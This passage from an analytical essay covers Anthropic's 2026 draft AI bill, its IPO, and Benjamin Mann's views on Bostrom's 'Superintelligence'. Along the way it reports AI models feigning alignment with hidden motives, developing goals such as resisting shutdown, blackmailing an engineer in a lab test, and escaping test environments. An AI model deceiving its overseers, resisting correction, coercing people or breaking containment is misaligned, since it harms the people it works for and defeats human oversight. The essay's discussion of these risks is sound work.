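Then, on 16 October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) explains why safety advocates objected. Outside evaluators would assess AI models, but could certify themselves as qualified. The government would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. The bill would also override several state laws on frontier AI. Hashim likes its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment, but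 judges it much weaker than a rival bill already before Congress.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought this missed the point, because a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would settle for. Cimino did promise to revise the language on state laws.

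Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the bill among several grievances that month. Another was about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards required as models become more capable. In their recorded conversation, the founders had compared the policy to the US Constitution and called it a "holy document". Calvin objected that the policy's third version had dropped the promise to slow down or stop, whatever rivals did, if Anthropic could not show that the risk was under control. Amodei conceded that Anthropic had made some mistakes, but defended this change as necessary flexibility.

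NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said at the Nasdaq that an "obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start. Outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on AI systems that build more powerful successors by themselves. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

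## Which of the book's claims does Mann still accept?

In July 2025, Mann still accepted Bostrom's main warning that superintelligence could end in catastrophe, and that people had to work on alignment before it arrived because they probably couldn't fix it afterwards. But he considered alignment much less difficult than he had in 2016, and he thought the book's picture of a dangerous AI locked in a box had become outdated.

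### What language models changed

Mann is more hopeful because language models "actually do really understand human values in a core way", as he puts it in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*. But he adds that the problem is "definitely not solved".

Bostrom did not think an AI would do what was intended just because it understood the intention. In the book, he considers the objection that a superintelligent AI would surely know what its programmers meant by happiness. He replies that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," but would still pursue the goal in its code, and would care about the programmers' intentions only when that helped it reach the goal.

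Mann's point weakens Bostrom's argument that an AI might understand human values only once it was too strong to correct. The reading group's notes on value loading, *Superintelligence 20*, list one solution Bostrom considered, which was to give an AI temporary goals and replace them once its concepts were good enough. That requires a period when the AI understands human values but is still too weak to resist, and language models have provided one. By 2023, GPT-4 could discuss happiness sensibly, and OpenAI could still retrain it whenever it liked.

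The computer scientist Ernest Davis had predicted something like this. The notes quote his view that understanding ethics as people do is "one of the easier problems facing AI". He argued that to manipulate people, an AI needs to understand their morals, and he saw no technical obstacle to making it follow morals it understood. He suggested telling it to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. He specified dead people so that the AI couldn't manipulate their preferences. A member of the reading group replied that the AI could rewrite the books about them instead.

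Davis was right that understanding would come fairly easily. But his proposal assumes that an AI will adopt an instruction as its own goal once it understands it, and Bostrom doubts this.

### The argument over GPT-4

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He was addressing Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger.

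Barnett agreed that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. His argument was about putting those values into a form programmers could use. An AI that understands people might still lie to them or keep quiet. Programmers wanted a function that could rate any outcome, so that they could build a machine to pursue the best ones.

MIRI had expected this to be difficult. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he described the scene in "Fantasia" where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to make that kind of mistake. GPT-4 usually did what people meant, and when asked whether an outcome was good, it answered about as sensibly as an average person.

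Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He said the difficulty was in shaping its preferences, and that complex values made this harder because the makers had more to get right. Another critic, apparently Bensinger, noted that a programmer could also give a machine access to human judgement by having it phone a stranger and ask what was good, but this wouldn't solve alignment. Other participants thought the comparison unfair because a stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the machine making the decision.

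MIRI's side conceded that AI had learned to handle language earlier than they expected. Yudkowsky thought this was slightly good news, because readable sentences might be part of an AI's thinking. But he thought the success of deep learning, the method behind these systems, was much worse news, because nobody can easily see how they reach their answers.

Vojta Kovarik, another participant, made the most useful contribution. He was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, but he argued that what matters is whether a powerful AI would care robustly. It would need to have no competing goals, apply its values correctly in new situations and keep them as it became much more capable. He would be more hopeful if users could not talk a model out of its rules, even without extra filters. Researchers can test for that, but they can't easily find out whether GPT-4 "really"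 cares by asking it.

Barnett reached a similarly limited conclusion in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He thought GPT-4's good behaviour was probably genuine, but acknowledged that this did not prove smarter-than-human systems would be easy to align. Mann's optimism is reasonable if it is limited in the same way. Language models have made it easier to tell an AI what people value, but it is still uncertain whether a much stronger AI would act on those values.

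### From understanding to behaviour

Mann also bases his case on Anthropic training its models to act on what they understand. He describes Constitutional AI, which starts from a list of principles in ordinary English, such as not exposing someone's passwords. The model answers a request and then checks its answer against the relevant principles. If the answer breaks one, the model criticises and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model to give the improved answer straight away.

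This method depends on the model understanding concepts such as cruelty, because it has to recognise cruelty to edit it out. Mann finds that understanding encouraging. With this method, programmers also don't need to define happiness in code. But it trains the model to give good answers, and an AI with other aims could learn to give them too.

Mann says that in laboratory tests, some models appeared aligned while pursuing an ulterior motive. He also warns that an AI left to improve itself could develop secret goals, such as gathering resources or resisting shutdown, and says Anthropic has seen this in experiments. Bostrom expected almost any capable agent to adopt these intermediate aims, so Mann evidently still accepts that part of the book.

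Some of these experiments were quite artificial. In the best known, a Claude model tried to blackmail an engineer, though Mann stresses that this happened in "a very specific laboratory setting". A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers. The test showed that a model could blackmail someone, but it is poor evidence of how often models would do so in ordinary use.

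### Letting God out of the box

Mann remembers "Superintelligence" as largely about "how do we keep God in a box". He finds it "both hilarious and terrifying" that people now give language models the whole internet and access to their bank accounts.

He didn't think this was very dangerous in 2025, because the models were still too weak. Anthropic rated its strongest at level 3 on its safety scale, which he described as perhaps a small risk of harm. At level 4, someone misusing a model could cause significant loss of life. A level 5 model could cause extinction, through misuse or its own aims. He says Anthropic's trials found that even level 3 models gave noticeably more help with making a biological weapon than a Google search did.

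The change is less of a problem for Bostrom than Mann suggests. Bostrom considered boxing only a stopgap, and the laboratory in his story of the treacherous turn also lets its AI out. People have connected AI to the world earlier and far more casually than in his story, so Mann's criticism applies mainly to the book's tone.

This may help explain why he now recommends Christian's "The Alignment Problem". Christian describes how machine-learning researchers try to teach systems what people want, which is closer to Mann's own work. Christian's book, published in 2020, also predates ChatGPT. Mann did not tell listeners to avoid Bostrom's book, and Lenny's Newsletter includes both books in its reading list for the episode.

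Mann also rejected the idea that AI can do little harm until it controls robots. He pointed out that North Korea earns money by hacking cryptocurrency exchanges and that Russian hackers have cut off electricity in Ukraine. He exaggerated the damage in Ukraine, recalling that millions of people lost power for days. The best-known attack, in December 2015, cut power to about 230,000 customers for several hours, but it does support his view that software alone can cause physical harm.

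Boxing became a practical problem in 2026, when models broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders came from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to Mowshowitz's summary of Calvin's criticisms, and Amodei agreed that the matter could have been handled better. Even if the original explanation was right, it supports Bostrom's low opinion of boxing, because a box can fail through its makers' mistakes as well as an AI's cunning.

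### Why the work has to start early

Mann still accepts Bostrom's claim that AI must be aligned before it becomes superintelligent. He says that once superintelligence exists, it will probably "be too late to align the models". *Superintelligence 12* gives Bostrom's version, that people get no second try if alignment fails. In 2025, Mann thought there was about an even chance of some kind of superintelligence by 2028, though he was mostly deferring to forecasters.

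However, he sets a lower bar for superintelligence than Bostrom does. When Rachitsky asked how he would recognise it, Mann returned to his "economic Turing test". An employer takes on an agent for one to three months, and the agent passes if the employer decides to hire it before learning that it is a machine. Mann would say that AI had transformed the economy if it could pass this test for about half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Another sign would be world economic growth above 10 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now.

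An AI could pass this test without meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires greatly exceeding people in virtually every area. It might do half the world's paid work and still be unable to stop its makers from retraining it. Mann's deadline is easier to defend for Bostrom's kind of superintelligence, so alignment may not have to be finished by his 2028 date.

Mann does accept that AI could improve itself, and he expects no limit to this as long as models can run experiments and learn from the results, as scientists do. But so far, progress has been more gradual than some early writers on AI risk imagined. In one of their scenarios, a single AI improves itself within days or months, before anyone has built anything remotely comparable. A contributor to *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) remembers finding this completely implausible in about 2018, and believes that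 deferring to MIRI's writing would have led to bad predictions. As Garfinkel argued, gradual progress gives researchers weaker systems to learn from, but they still have to use the time to study them.

### Easy, hard or close to impossible

Mann bases his view of the odds on an Anthropic essay whose title he half remembers, evidently "Core Views on AI Safety" from 2023. It describes three scenarios for how hard alignment could be.

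| How hard is alignment? | What Anthropic should do, in Mann's account | His evidence against this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, and happens by default | Speed up progress and bring people the benefits | Models have behaved deceptively in laboratory tests |
| Hard, but possible | Do the alignment research, because it could decide the outcome | None; he thinks this is the most likely |
| Close to impossible | Prove it, and persuade the world to slow down | Alignment techniques seem to be working |

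Mann admits that persuading the world to slow down would be extremely hard, but he sees a precedent in international efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In the middle scenario, he expects things to go badly if companies do whatever makes the most money.

Mann has good reason to reject the easy scenario, but his case against the near-impossible one is weaker. If the treacherous turn is real, alignment techniques could appear to work until AI became powerful enough for their failure to matter.

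In an outside review in 2026, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz's summary. The review did not settle the matter, because a low risk today fits both scenarios. Models may still be too weak for an alignment failure to be catastrophic.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's approach suits people who consider the problems difficult but solvable with its methods. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. The middle scenario, where the problems are difficult but solvable, also best justifies Mann's decision to help found the company. Mann may still be right, but this is a reason to give outside reviews more weight than the company's own confidence.

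### A risk of up to ten per cent

Mann put the chance of an existential catastrophe or another extremely bad outcome from AI at "somewhere between 0 and 10%". He did not try to be more precise because people are bad at estimating small probabilities and there are few comparable technologies to learn from. He does not appear to have published a newer estimate, so it is unclear whether the events of 2026 changed his mind.

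Mann thinks things will most likely go well, but compares the risk to boarding an aeroplane. Anyone told they had a 1 per cent chance of dying on their next flight would think twice, and with AI the whole future of humanity is at stake.

A rough calculation shows why such a risk could justify a career. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If a thousand safety workers together reduced the risk to 0.9 per cent, they would prevent 8 million expected deaths, an average of 8,000 each, not counting future generations.

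The assumed reduction is doubtful because nobody can measure it. The next worker might also achieve much less than the average. If that person's work made AI more dangerous by speeding it up, as critics say OpenAI's early work did, the result would be negative. At the bottom of Mann's range, where the risk is zero, there would be nothing to prevent.

Mann's comparison also leaves out the harm that could come from not building superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive will eventually die, and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building such an AI would kill everyone. Bostrom replies that "one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Import AI, 2026, a newsletter by Anthropic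 co-founder Jack Clark).

Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years, but would live 400 if superintelligence went well and die at once if it went badly. With a 10 per cent risk of disaster, they would live another 360 years on average. The average stays above 40 years as long as the risk is below 90 per cent. Bostrom's models also allow for safety improving over time and for extra years being worth less, but he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

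Bostrom still worries about AI. In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he said that frontier models were starting to become aware of their situation and capable of strategic thinking, both of which a treacherous turn would require. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considers only the interests of people who already exist. In its opening note, he explains that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk, which "Superintelligence" had made the main moral priority, at least from an impersonal point of view. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would accept far less risk, because those generations would lose everything in a disaster but might lose very little from a delay.
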